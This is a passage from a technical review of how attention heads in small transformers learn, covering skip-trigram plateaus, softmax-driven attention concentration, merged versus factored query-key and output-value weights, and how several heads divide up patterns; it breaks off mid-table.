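With $r=0.2$, this is 1.8 for $d=64$ and 6.4 for $d=1024$. By the same reasoning, a common skip trigram should speed up the learning of a rarer one that depends on the same attention scores. The benefit is temporary, because after the plateau the model learns the remaining directions more slowly than it would from varied data.

### Does the prediction survive in a full transformer?

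Zucchet and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary transformers, in which attention depends on the input. The relevant token now appeared at a random position, and an extra input marked it. The loss still showed a plateau and a sharp drop, but the power laws changed:

| Model | How the plateau grows |
|---|---|
| Simplified model, gradient flow | $T^{0.99}\,d^{0.49}$ |
| One layer, one head, stochastic gradient descent | $T^{1.07}\,d^{1.44}$ |
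| One layer, one head, Adam | $T^{0.57}\,d^{1.31}$ |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | $T^{0.80}\,d^{1.29}$ |

With stochastic gradient descent, the plateau's dependence on length is close to the prediction. With Adam, doubling the length makes the plateau only about 1.5 times as long. The dependence on $d$ is much steeper than predicted in every transformer trained. In these experiments, the optimizer and the details of the task both affect the exponents, but the paper does not derive the new values.

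Zucchet and colleagues also tested associative recall, where the prompt lists keys and their values. Doubling the number of key-value pairs made the plateau almost five times as long. They suggest the plateau grows because two attention patterns must form together and each forms more slowly in a longer text, though they left that idea for later work. Repetition within a prompt made the model learn up to four times faster, and repetition across prompts up to twice as fast.

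Too much repetition caused a problem here. If the key occurs several times in the prompt, the model can often answer correctly by choosing the most frequent value. This works on the training data but fails on prompts without repetition. Faster training on a repeated pattern may therefore produce a different circuit from the intended one.

### Which source tokens gain attention?

Filler is useless by construction, but ordinary text often contains several informative tokens that compete for the same attention. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of this competition in *Scan and Snap*, using a one-layer softmax model trained on next-token prediction. They trained the merged tables directly, one for attention scores and one for outputs, starting every entry at zero.

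Tian and colleagues distinguish tokens that occur before only one possible next token from tokens that occur before several. Suppose the current token is "the" and the next is either "spoon" or "pen". "Soup" and "ladle" might occur only in texts that continue with "spoon", while "and" occurs in both kinds of text. The researchers proved that tokens like "soup" and "ladle" gain attention and that a token like "and" loses it, at least when it is the only token that occurs in both kinds of text.

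The scores of the informative tokens do not rise equally. If "soup" is twice as common as "ladle" in the texts that continue with "spoon", it starts with twice as much attention. The formula implies that by the time the score of "soup" has risen by 1, the score of "ladle" has risen by only 0.12, and "soup" gets 4.8 times as much attention. A small difference in frequency can thus become a large difference in the QK table.

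This process slows down before one token receives all the attention. Once the output table predicts the next token well, little gradient remains, and the attention pattern changes only logarithmically with time. In a test on Wikipedia text with ordinary weights, the first layer's attention became sparse and then seemed to stop changing, although the learning rate stayed the same. Raising only the output table's learning rate made the final attention less concentrated.

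The proof assumes very long texts, no information about position, and a destination token that is always the same for a given next token. It also assumes that the output table learns much faster than the attention scores, so one can solve for the outputs first. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) finds a similar order in transformers that start from small weights, where the value weights grow substantially while the query and key weights stay small.

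The one-pattern model supports this assumption only in part. The OV entry moves first when both halves have the same learning rate. But in the run with $T=64$, attention on the right token had already risen by 60% while $v$ was still below its target. The two stages separate cleanly only when the pattern is weak or the outputs have a higher learning rate. In the model of Zucchet and colleagues, the output side moves first even though it learns more slowly.

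### Concentrated attention that the task does not require

In the one-pattern model, attention concentrates because any attention on filler adds noise. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a model in which attention doesn't need to concentrate. Its output is a trainable matrix times a softmax of trainable scores, and the target is fixed. The model could spread its attention over every position and still fit the target perfectly.

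Let $a_i$ be the attention on position $i$ and $q_i$ its score, and let $u_i$ measure how far the value at that position moves the output in the right direction. With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two possible answers, and a target direction of length one, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \gamma\,a_i, \qquad \frac{dq_i}{dt} = \gamma\,a_i\Big(u_i-\sum_j a_j u_j\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is positive and shrinks as the prediction improves. A position's score rises if its value is more useful than the average and falls if it is less useful. More attention then makes the value improve faster, which puts it further above the average. Varre and colleagues proved that the positions never change order, that the gaps between their values keep growing, and that in the limit all the attention goes to the position whose value was most useful at the start. When the starting values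 are random, so is the winner.

Attention may take a long time to get close to the limit, because their bound on the other positions' share shrinks only as fast as the inverse of the logarithm of training time. Their result is therefore more compatible with the slowdown that Tian and colleagues found than the two conclusions suggest, since both describe attention that keeps concentrating at a logarithmic pace.

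How far attention concentrates depends on the loss. Under squared error, $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially, so the total push on the scores is finite and attention concentrates only partly. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the push continues. Concentration also depends on normalisation, which compares each position with the average. In simulations, attention did not concentrate in this way when a sigmoid or ReLU, which treats each position separately, replaced softmax. Softmax alone did not produce the effect either, because the scores and values had to train together.

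The theory covers one fixed target with a gradient that always points in the same direction, so it applies to real transformers only by analogy. Experiments give the analogy some support. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models that differed in their attention function, one using softmax and the other an unnormalised sigmoid, and the softmax model's heads were much more concentrated.

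They also trained small two-layer models on a task that an induction head can solve and looked for attention sinks. These are heads that put nearly all their attention on the first token when there is nothing useful to find. Attention functions that were positive and normalised, like softmax, produced more sinks. When the loss ignored the random tokens, almost no sinks formed with any attention function, so the training signal matters as well as the softmax.

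Concentrating attention on one token can make a model fragile. In one classification task, every input token revealed the correct label, but a one-layer, one-head softmax model relied so heavily on a single token that swapping it often changed the model's answer. Adding heads and layers reduced the problem because different heads attended to different tokens.

A small entry in a QK table may reflect competition between tokens for attention rather than a rare pattern in the training text. If "soup" and "ladle" both predict "spoon", a head may learn to attend almost entirely to "soup". The entry for "ladle" would then be small even if the pattern "ladle … the, then spoon" were common.

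### What removing the softmax keeps and loses

How much leaving out softmax hurts performance depends on the task. In a single skip trigram, a linear head can give every filler token a score of zero and do perfectly well. It does much worse when the right token is defined by comparison with the others. In one version of the task that Duranthon and colleagues studied, the relevant token is the one furthest along a hidden direction. As texts get longer, the error of linear attention approaches that of a model that always outputs zero, while softmax attention can still solve the task exactly. Linear attention also does worse when texts vary in length, because nothing rescales its output.

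| Feature | With linear attention | With softmax attention | Does it survive without softmax? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two parts | The effect is $qv$ | The effect is $av$ | Yes |
| Plateau | Comes from a saddle and depends on the starting weights | Comes from low initial attention and grows with $T$ | Yes, with a different cause |
| Pattern frequency | A tenth as frequent takes ten times as long | The same | Yes |
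| Pattern strength | Weaker patterns take longer, roughly as $1/s$ | Weak patterns take longer, as $1/s^2$ | Yes, but less steeply |
| Rank limit | One head cannot give every skip trigram its own strength | The same for what a source token writes directly, though competition offers a way round it | Yes |
| Competition between source tokens | Each token's contribution is independent of the others | More attention to one token means less for the rest, which makes Shlegeris's four-string task solvable | No |
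| Positive weights | Scores can be negative, so a head can reverse an effect | A head can only vary how much of an effect it applies | No |
| Uniform start | Zero weights give zero attention and no gradient | Zero weights give attention of $1/T$, so the OV entry moves first | No, unless one adds a constant to the scores |
| Saturation | The error shrinks exponentially | Attention approaches 1 ever more slowly, and the loss falls as $1/(4t)$ | No |
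| Pull towards sparse attention | Training does not favour a single position | Joint training of scores and values concentrates attention, even where the task does not require it | No |

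## Does merging weights into QK and OV matrices change learning?

Merging the weights changes how a head learns, but not which functions it can compute, as long as the merged matrices keep the head's rank limit. Keeping the original weight matrices separate lengthens the plateaus in the loss, can split one drop into several, and leads training to different solutions among those that fit the data equally well.

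### The same functions, if the rank limit stays

Many different pairs of query and key weights give the same QK matrix. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026), which is about combining two trained transformers into one, gives an example of what goes wrong when one ignores this. Suppose two heads have the same QK matrix, but the second has queries $c$ times as large and keys $c$ times as small. Averaging the queries, averaging the keys and multiplying the results gives the shared QK matrix times

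$$\frac{(1+c)(1+1/c)}{4}$$

All scores become 1.56 times as large when $c=4$ and zero when $c=-1$, even though the two heads computed the same function. Averaging the merged matrices would have returned the original head.

In the typical model of Elhage and colleagues, a head has 98,304 query and key weights, and the product of its query and key matrices has rank at most 64. A freely trained merged matrix has 589,824 entries and can reach rank 768, so it can represent functions that no single head of that model can. The higher rank limit makes no difference for one skip trigram, because a table with one nonzero entry has rank one.

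Many current language models have no single QK matrix at all. They use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, write the resulting score between positions $i$ and $j$ as

$$x_i\, Q\, R_{i-j}\, K^T x_j^T$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are row vectors. The rotation $R_{i-j}$ sits between the two factors and depends on the distance, so each distance has its own merged matrix. The OV matrix is unaffected.

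### Four factors instead of two

The two-number model of a skip trigram used one QK entry and one OV entry. A real head builds each of these from two factors, which makes four. Let $q$, $k$, $v$ and $o$ now stand for single query, key, value and output weights, leave out softmax, and suppose that the pattern occurs in every example. The prediction is $w=qkvo$, and gradient flow on the squared error gives

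$$\frac{dq}{dt} = kvo\,(s-w)$$

with matching equations for the other three. If all four start at the same positive value $x$, they stay equal, so $w=x^4$ and

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 4x^3\frac{dx}{dt} = 4x^6(s-w) = 4w^{3/2}(s-w)$$

With two factors, the right-hand side was $2w(s-w)$. Near zero, the two-factor prediction grows at a constant percentage rate, $2s$. The four-factor rate is $4s\sqrt w$, which is itself tiny while $w$ is tiny. For $s=1$, the time to reach $w$ from $w_0$ is

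$$t = \frac12\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_0}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt w}+\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt w-\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{w_0}\right]$$

| Factors | Starting product $w_0$ | Time to 10% of target | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.01 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Four | 0.01 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Two | 0.0001 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Four | 0.0001 | 48.6 | 49.7 | 50.4 |

Making the starting product $w_0$ a hundred times smaller doubles the two-factor half-time but multiplies the four-factor one by more than ten. For small starts, the four-factor half-time is about $1/(2s\sqrt{w_0})$, while the two-factor half-time grows only logarithmically as $w_0$ shrinks. The rise itself takes slightly less time with four factors, 1.8 units against 2.2, so the loss curve looks even more abrupt.

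Even this comparison favors the four-factor model, because its weights must start at 0.32 to give a product of 0.01, while the two-factor model's weights start at 0.1. If every weight starts at 0.1 in both models, the half-time is 2.3 for the two-factor model and 50 for the four-factor model.

Factoring also restores the saddle that softmax had removed. With merged weights, an OV entry of zero still had a gradient. If that entry is instead the product $vo$, neither $v$ nor $o$ has a gradient while both are zero, and the same holds for $q$ and $k$. A factored head with all its weights at zero therefore never starts to learn, with or without softmax.

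Real training starts from random weights near this saddle, not exactly on it. We can put the factors into the softmax equations of the previous section. Let $g=qk$ be the score advantage of the right token and $u=vo$ the OV entry, with equal factors within each pair. For long texts with $s=1$, and while attention is still low, the equations become

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2u\,(e^g-u)}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = \frac{2g\,u\,e^g}{T}$$

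The term $-u$ in the first bracket comes from the filler noise and holds the OV product near 1 until attention rises. In a numerical solution, attention takes off at a time of about $4T$ if both products start at 0.01 and about $9T$ if they start at 0.0001, compared with about $1.5T$ for merged weights starting at zero. The plateau is still proportional to the length of the text, but it depends on the starting weights again. The OV product still grows first, since the QK product's growth depends on it.

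### When factored training is merged training at a different speed

For whole matrices, we can compare the two kinds of training exactly if the factors are balanced. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, by Rahul Vashisht and Harish Ramaswamy, works this out using results from deep linear networks. For the OV matrix $C=W_OW_V$, balance means

$$W_O^TW_O = W_VW_V^T$$

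With single numbers, this says only that the two factors have the same size. Factors that start balanced stay balanced under gradient flow. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the merged matrix, merged training follows $dC/dt=-G$, and balanced factored training follows

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -\left[(CC^T)^{1/2}\,G + G\,(C^TC)^{1/2}\right]$$

The square roots are easier to understand through the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of parts. Each part links one input direction to one output direction (its singular vectors) and has a strength, the singular value $\sigma$. Factoring makes each part's strength change $2\sigma$ times as fast as it would in a merged matrix, so strengths below one half change more slowly and those above one half change faster. The same formula holds for the QK matrix.

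Vashisht and Ramaswamy summarise this as merged training with a learning rate that increases over time. This summary describes a single growing pattern well, but it is incomplete for several patterns, because each has a different strength and therefore a different learning rate at the same moment.

Random starting weights are not exactly balanced, and gradient flow does not balance them. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that the difference between the two sides of the balance condition stays constant, for both the QK factors and the OV factors. They also showed that, for generic weights, an attention layer with one head has no other independent conserved quantities, and Tran and colleagues proved the corresponding result for several heads. If the starting weights are small, this fixed imbalance matters little once the weights have grown. With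 weight decay at rate $\lambda$, the imbalance shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, by the theorem of Marcotte and colleagues.

The choice of optimizer matters more. Marcotte and colleagues showed that under stochastic gradient descent, the conserved quantities drift by at most a constant times the number of steps times the squared step size, as long as the gradients stay bounded. For a simplified version of Adam, their numerical search found no conserved quantities, except when both factors are single numbers. The exact equivalence with rescaled merged training therefore need not hold for language models, which researchers usually train with Adam or a close relative. Rotary encoding weakens the equivalence further. It splits the query and key columns into pairs, and Tran and colleagues proved that training then conserves only one number per pair on the QK side, the difference in total squared size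 between the query and key columns, which is not enough to keep the factors balanced.

### Which half of the head learns faster

Factoring changes how fast each half of the head learns, so it can also change how much of the task each half learns. Vashisht and Ramaswamy tested all four combinations of merged or factored QK and OV weights. Their artificial task had four classes, each with its own final token and correct next token. Each class had ten informative tokens of its own, and ten common tokens appeared in all classes. The vocabulary had 50 tokens, and each sequence was 64 tokens long. They trained every model with stochastic gradient descent until the loss was below 0.001.

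All four versions predicted the right token confidently, but they attended differently. The two with merged OV weights mostly put strong attention on the informative tokens. The fully factored version made many correct predictions while giving those tokens little attention. Raising the learning rate of the query and key weights made the fully factored and fully merged versions resemble the one with factored QK and merged OV weights.

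The rescaling formula offers an explanation. Cross-entropy keeps increasing the weights, so their singular values can pass one half, and above that point factoring speeds up learning. A factored OV matrix can then make the predictions good before training has sharpened attention much. To test this, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the share of attention on informative tokens, trained only the output side, and measured how much the loss would fall if that share rose by 0.005. With factored OV weights, this benefit shrank rapidly once the share reached 40%, while with merged OV weights it stayed substantial over a much wider range.

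They then derived equations for the fully merged model, with separate learning rates $\eta_{QK}$ and $\eta_{OV}$. There are $M$ classes with $b$ informative tokens each, and a sequence has $m$ informative positions and $n$ background positions. In their equations, $q$ is again the score advantage of an informative token, $v$ the strength of the OV table, and $a$ the total attention on informative positions:

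$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{\eta_{OV}\,a}{b\,(e^{av}+M-1)}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\eta_{QK}\,(M-1)\,a(1-a)\,v}{Mb^2\,(e^{av}+M-1)}, \qquad a=\frac{me^q}{me^q+n}$$

Both $q$ and $v$ start at zero. The derivation assumes that tokens of different classes are orthogonal to each other and to background tokens, and that background tokens average to zero. Until attention saturates, $v$ grows as $\log t$ and $q$ as $\log^2 t$.

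Dividing one equation by the other removes time altogether. With $r=\eta_{QK}/\eta_{OV}$, the result integrates to

$$q+\frac mn\,(e^q-1) = \frac{r\,(M-1)}{2Mb}\,v^2$$

While $q$ is small, it grows in proportion to $v^2$, which explains the squared logarithm. Once attention saturates, the exponential term dominates and $q$ grows only as the logarithm of $v$.

This relation also gives the attention at any chosen accuracy. Vashisht and Ramaswamy's simulation uses five classes, 50 informative tokens per class, five informative positions and 50 background positions. With these values, when the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, the informative positions receive 12% of the attention for $r=0.01$, 44% for $r=1$ and 98% for $r=100$, compared with 9% under uniform attention. Models with the same loss can therefore look very different to someone who inspects only their attention.

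The tests on real text used three datasets in which annotations mark the relevant words. SQuAD contains questions about short passages, and HateXplain contains social media posts labelled for hate speech. The third dataset tests whether a model can match a verb to its subject. Vashisht and Ramaswamy multiplied only the QK learning rate and averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Layers | QK learning rate | Test score | Examples with most attention on relevant words |
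|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 6 | ×20 | 56.1 → 56.9 | 13% → 43% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1 | ×100 | 92.4 → 93.4 | 42% → 77% |
| HateXplain | 1 | ×30 | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0% → 44% |

Attention became much sharper, while test scores hardly changed. The effect was smaller in deeper HateXplain models, where the last column rose from 5% to 10% with two layers and from 9% to 13% with four. The researchers also removed the most-attended words to test whether predictions depended on them. In SQuAD, removing them changed the predicted probability by 0.53 after faster QK learning, compared with 0.38 before. For subject–verb agreement, the change rose from 0.24 to 0.30, a difference well within the uncertainty.

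None of the tests on real text involved merging weights. They are good evidence that the relative speed of the two halves affects attention, but only the artificial task shows that merging changes that relative speed enough to matter. Vashisht and Ramaswamy caution that sharper attention does not necessarily explain a model's reasoning. They left other ways of changing the relative speed, such as unequal starting weights, for later work.

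### One drop in the loss or several

Merging can also change the number of plateaus. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained linear attention to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The task was much like Mainali and Teixeira's, except that each answer was a single number. Each input had $D$ numbers. One version of the model merged each head's key and query weights, and the other kept them separate.

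When the merged version started from small weights, its loss had one plateau and then one abrupt drop. Its equations have only two kinds of fixed point, the saddle at zero and the full solution. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the prediction follows a logistic curve, as in the two-number model.

With separate keys and queries of rank one, there are $2^D$ fixed points, one for each subset of directions the model could have learned. Training from a small start visits only $D+1$ of them, learning the directions in order from most to least variable. Zhang and colleagues used four directions with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 31 examples per prompt. Their formula predicts a loss of 1 at the start, then 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and finally 0.14, and the simulated plateaus matched these values. If training stops partway, the model performs regression using only the directions it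 has learned. Training to the end produces the same function whether the key and query weights are merged or separate.

The length of the plateaus follows the pattern from the four-factor calculation, here with three factors: a key, a query and a value. Near zero, the equation for a head that is learning a direction with variance $\lambda$ reduces to

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2v^2$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. The head therefore needs a time of about $\tau/(\lambda^2v_0)$ to leave its plateau. In the merged version, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the inverse starting size.

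Real heads have rank above one, and rank affects the number of plateaus. With eight directions, rank-one keys and queries gave eight clear plateaus, rank two gave four and rank four gave two. All the key–query pairs in a head share one value weight. The first pair learns slowly until that weight grows, but the next pairs learn quickly because the weight is already large.

This sharing also explains an apparent conflict with Mainali and Teixeira, who found several plateaus even though they merged their weights. Their answers were vectors, so each direction had its own entry in both the QK and OV matrices, and therefore its own small product to grow. In the merged model of Zhang and colleagues, all directions in a head share one value weight, so they leave the saddle together. The number of plateaus depends on how many patterns need to grow their own small product, not just on whether the weights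 are merged.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with softmax, using six runs of each version. Merged weights again gave one abrupt drop in loss, and separate rank-one weights gave several. In linear attention, larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and with the largest ones the loss fell smoothly in both versions.

### Which solution training prefers

When many QK matrices fit the data equally well, training a merged matrix can favour a different one from training separate key and query matrices. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, studied a binary classifier in which only the attention weights are trained. Earlier work had shown that a merged matrix tends towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Sheen and colleagues proved that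 training separate key and query matrices instead favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

Minimising the nuclear norm tends to produce matrices of low rank. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0 has a nuclear norm of 3, while one with 2 and 2 has a norm of 4. The Frobenius norm reverses the order, with 3 for the first and 2.8 for the second.

For skip trigrams, this could affect the unwanted ones. Suppose "the" should attend to "soup" and "a" should attend to "ink", and the training text never combines them the other way round. The data then say nothing about two of the four QK entries:

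| QK entries | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the two useful pairs, 0 for the others | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 for all four pairs | 2 | 2 |

Merged training favors leaving the unused entries at zero. Factored training favors both tables equally, so this preference does not prevent unwanted skip trigrams. However, the proof by Sheen and colleagues relies on strong assumptions: all the uninformative tokens in an input must be equally unhelpful, the direction of the weights must converge, and the keys and queries must start out aligned with the data.

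Weight decay produces a similar difference without those assumptions. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) uses the inequality

$$\|AB^T\|_* \le \tfrac12\left(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\right)$$

where the left side is the nuclear norm of the product and the right side contains the Frobenius norms of the factors. Penalising the squared size of both factors therefore limits the nuclear norm of the QK or OV matrix. The same penalty on a merged matrix limits its Frobenius norm.

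In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), Lavie, Fischer and colleagues calculated when merging the weights makes a negligible difference. Their theory is Bayesian, so it describes which weights are probable given the data instead of following training step by step. If the query and key weights have a normal prior, the resulting prior on their product acts like a Frobenius penalty on small singular values and a nuclear penalty on large ones. Replacing the two factors with one matrix is harmless when the head dimension is much larger than the model dimension, but in ordinary heads it is much smaller. For a head dimension of 64 and a model dimension of 768, they estimate that a typical singular value is about seven times the value at which the penalty changes from one form to the other. They also derived a weaker condition for attention patterns, under which merging is harmless if both dimensions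 are much larger than the number of tokens in the text. A head with 64 dimensions meets this condition only on very short texts.

### Reading a merged matrix through its singular vectors

Researchers can train the factors separately and still merge them afterwards to see what the head does. If each token has its own dimension, the merged matrix is a readable table. In a real model, tokens and other properties of the text share dimensions, and researchers often look at the singular vectors of the QK matrix instead. They hope that each pair of singular vectors corresponds to a pair of features, which are properties that the model represents as directions in the residual stream. In the four-token example with "soup" and "the", the QK matrix has only one nonzero entry, so the correspondence is exact, with "the" as one singular vector and "soup" as the other.

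In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested the idea in a toy model whose features they could observe directly. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and recover them. It also had a head with separate query and key weights, which had to attend whenever one particular feature appeared at the destination and another at the source. After training, the merged QK matrix had one large singular value, and its singular vectors matched those two features. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head learned 20 such pairs, and the singular vectors matched all of them.

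Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. Training made the toy model's features nearly perpendicular, since overlapping features are harder to recover. Franco and colleagues proved that the match is exact for a single pair when the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when they overlap only a little. When the head needed more features than it had dimensions, some features shared singular vectors, though most singular vectors still matched a feature.

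In the experiments with several pairs, each pair had a different target strength, which avoids ambiguity in the singular vectors. If two parts of a matrix have the same singular value, any rotation of their singular vectors describes the matrix equally well, so two equally strong skip trigrams could appear as two mixtures of both. The toy head also learned its strongest pairs first, as expected from the rescaling formula for factored weights.

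The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows their true features. Franco and colleagues studied the heads that identify indirect objects in Pythia-160M, a small open model. For each attended token, they calculated how far its score exceeded the average score of the others and divided this difference among the head's 64 pairs of singular vectors. One to four pairs usually accounted for the whole difference. This sparsity disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so low rank alone does not explain it. GPT-2 gave similar results. The largest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values, so examining only the pairs with the largest singular values could miss the ones that matter for a given text.

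### What carries over from merged models

Results about what a trained head can compute also hold for factored weights, though rotary encoding complicates this. Results about training also hold when they depend on the data or on the general product structure. Results that depend on the exact starting weights, on relative learning speeds or on which of several equally good solutions training reaches need a new calculation or a test with separate factors.

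| Finding from merged models | With separate factors |
|---|---|
| One head cannot give every skip trigram its own strength | Still true |
| Two softmax heads can solve Shlegeris's four-string task | Still true |
| A skip trigram forms along an S-shaped curve from a small start | Still true, with a longer plateau |
| A pattern that is a tenth as frequent takes ten times as long | Still true without softmax, from the same starting weights |
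| Without softmax, the delay grows with the logarithm of $1/w_0$ | It grows as $1/\sqrt{w_0}$ |
| With softmax, the plateau lasts in proportion to the length of the text | Still true, but the starting weights matter too |
| With softmax, the OV entry can start growing from zero | False, because both of its factors have zero gradient |
| The number of plateaus | Can change, depending on rank and on which weights the patterns share |
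| How strongly a trained head attends to the right tokens | Can change, even at the same loss |
| Which of several equally good QK matrices training finds | Can change, with low rank more likely |

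## How do several heads divide up the patterns?

When a task contains several patterns, the heads of a small transformer usually start by learning the same one, generally the one that lowers the loss fastest, and only later learn different ones. The calculations so far could not show this because most of them followed one head learning one pattern.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, by Oğuz Kaan Yüksel, Rodrigo Alvarez Lucendo and Nicolas Flammarion. They trained a one-layer softmax transformer with three heads on a task that needs three different attention patterns.

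### Three groups of positions

The vocabulary has 50 tokens, and each token depends on the 12 before it. These 12 positions form three groups: the four most recent tokens, the four before those, and the four furthest back. If we write each token as a vector with a single 1 and let $\bar x_k$ be the average of the four vectors in group $k$, the true logits for the next token are

$$A_1\bar x_1 + A_2\bar x_2 + A_3\bar x_3$$

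Each $A_k$ is a fixed random orthogonal matrix multiplied by a strength. The strengths are 28.9, 17 and 10, so the nearest group matters most.

One attention layer can solve this with one head per group. Each head attends equally to its four positions, and its OV matrix applies the matching $A_k$. If attention depends only on position, the layer needs at least three heads, for much the same reason that one head cannot give every skip trigram its own strength.

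Three heads could also divide the work less neatly. For example, in a smaller case with two positions and two heads, one head could put 2/3 of its attention on the first position and 1/3 on the second and apply $2A_1-A_2$, while the other reverses those weights and applies $2A_2-A_1$. Their sum is exactly $A_1$ at the first position and $A_2$ at the second, so this solution has the same loss as one in which each head handles a single position.

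### All heads start with the same group

The main experiment used a fairly standard transformer block, including an MLP and layer normalisation. The heads attended as follows:

| Training step | Attention of the three heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | All spread evenly |
| 60 | All mostly on group 1, with a little on group 2 |
| 300 | Two on group 1, one on group 2 |
| 1,000 | One on each group |

Early in training, every head learns from group 1, in what Yüksel and colleagues call the competitive phase. In the cooperative phase that follows, heads switch to the other groups one at a time. Training consistently ended with the clean division rather than one of the overlapping alternatives.

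They also trained transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens, and compared these models' predictions with the main model's. The main model's predictions first came close to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. Each stage therefore added a usable pattern, with both its attention and the matching matrix.

### Which changes remove a stage

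To find out what causes the stages, the researchers simplified the model until it was attention-only, with no layer normalisation or residual connections and with the key and query weights merged. They also shortened each group to two positions. They then varied the starting weights, the data and the optimizer, in some cases using the full model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove layer normalisation and residual connections | Stages remain |
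| Merge the key and query weights | Stages remain |
| Replace AdamW with stochastic gradient descent | Stages remain |
| Make the furthest group the most important | Stages remain and are generally easier to see |
| Start all heads exactly alike | The model learns only one pattern |
| Make all three groups equally important | Two stages instead of three |
| Use fewer training sequences | Fewer stages |

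When the groups were equally strong, small differences in the starting weights determined which pattern the model learned first, and it then learned the other two together. When each group was 1.3 times as strong as the next, the model learned the patterns in three overlapping stages. At 1.5 times, the stages were more distinct.

The effect of dataset size suggests that a model stopped early behaves like one with a shorter context. When trained on 600 sequences instead of 9,000, the model gave the third group very little attention, even after it had begun to fit noise in the training data. The paper suggests that this could help when data are scarce, since a simpler model needs fewer examples.

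The published settings list only one random seed, so the evidence for generality comes from the number of variations, not from repeated runs. The order was less predictable in one variation, where the groups overlapped. It was no longer clear which positions mattered most, and models with three and four heads learned them in different orders.

### Why every head chooses the strongest pattern

Yüksel and colleagues explain the stages with a simpler version of the task. Each group is a single position, the output is a vector instead of a set of probabilities, and the loss is squared error. They keep the softmax and, like Zucchet and colleagues, give each head a trainable score for every position.

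Let $a_{hp}$ be the attention of head $h$ on position $p$, and let $V_h$ be the head's OV matrix. Together, the heads apply the matrix $\sum_h a_{hp}V_h$ to the token at position $p$. The correct matrix there is $A_p$, which is zero for irrelevant positions. The analysis assumes that tokens at different positions are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. The errors at different positions then simply add up, and apart from a constant due to noise, the loss is

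$$L=\frac12\sum_p\Big\|A_p-\sum_h a_{hp}V_h\Big\|^2$$

Stacking the matrices for all positions gives a three-dimensional array, or tensor. Each head can contribute one matrix multiplied by one list of attention weights, and training has to build the target from these pieces. This is a tensor factorisation problem, which researchers had already studied outside transformers.

Let $E_p$ be the remaining error at position $p$, and let $u_{hp}$ measure how well $V_h$ matches that error. Under gradient flow, the OV matrices and the scores $q_{hp}$ follow

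$$\frac{dV_h}{dt}=\sum_p a_{hp}E_p, \qquad \frac{dq_{hp}}{dt}=a_{hp}\Big(u_{hp}-\sum_j a_{hj}u_{hj}\Big)$$

The second equation works as it did in the single-head model of Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, with attention growing wherever the head is more useful than average. The heads now influence one another, but only through the shared errors $E_p$.

Suppose that attention starts even and the OV matrices start at zero. The OV matrices change first, as they did with a single pattern, and each becomes a mixture of all the $A_p$. If the $A_p$ are orthogonal to one another, the mixture matches each position in proportion to the square of its strength. One simulation used 40 positions, three of them relevant, with strengths 2.89, 1.7 and 1. The formula implies that attention to the strongest position at first rises about three times as fast as attention to the second and nearly twelve times as fast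 as attention to the third. Every head receives the same signal, so they all shift attention toward the strongest position.

The researchers proved that when the relevant matrices are orthogonal and have different strengths, $h$ heads that start exactly alike each end up with all their attention on the strongest position and an OV matrix of $A_1/h$. The start must also not favour any other position over the strongest one, which is true when attention is spread evenly and the OV matrices are zero. In the simulation's three-head model, each head would have done a third of the same job, and the squared error would have fallen from 12.2 to 3.9.

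At that point the error at the strongest position is zero, and no head attends anywhere else, so all the gradients vanish. This is why the exactly symmetric model never learned a second pattern.

Real heads start slightly different. If these initial differences are at most $\varepsilon$, the heads stay close for a time that grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This result limits how fast the heads can separate but does not prove that they will separate.

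### One head leaves and the others compensate

Suppose one of three heads still attends slightly to the second position. Its OV matrix begins to learn $A_2$, which reduces the error there. But the head still attends mainly to the first position, so it also wrongly applies $A_2$ to the token there. The other two heads correct this by learning a negative amount of $A_2$.

For example, say that head 3 puts 80% of its attention on the first position and 20% on the second. To produce $A_2$ at the second position, its OV matrix must be $5A_2$, which also adds $4A_2$ at the first. Each of the other heads then needs the OV matrix $\frac12A_1-2A_2$:

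| Position | Heads 1 and 2 together | Head 3 | Total |
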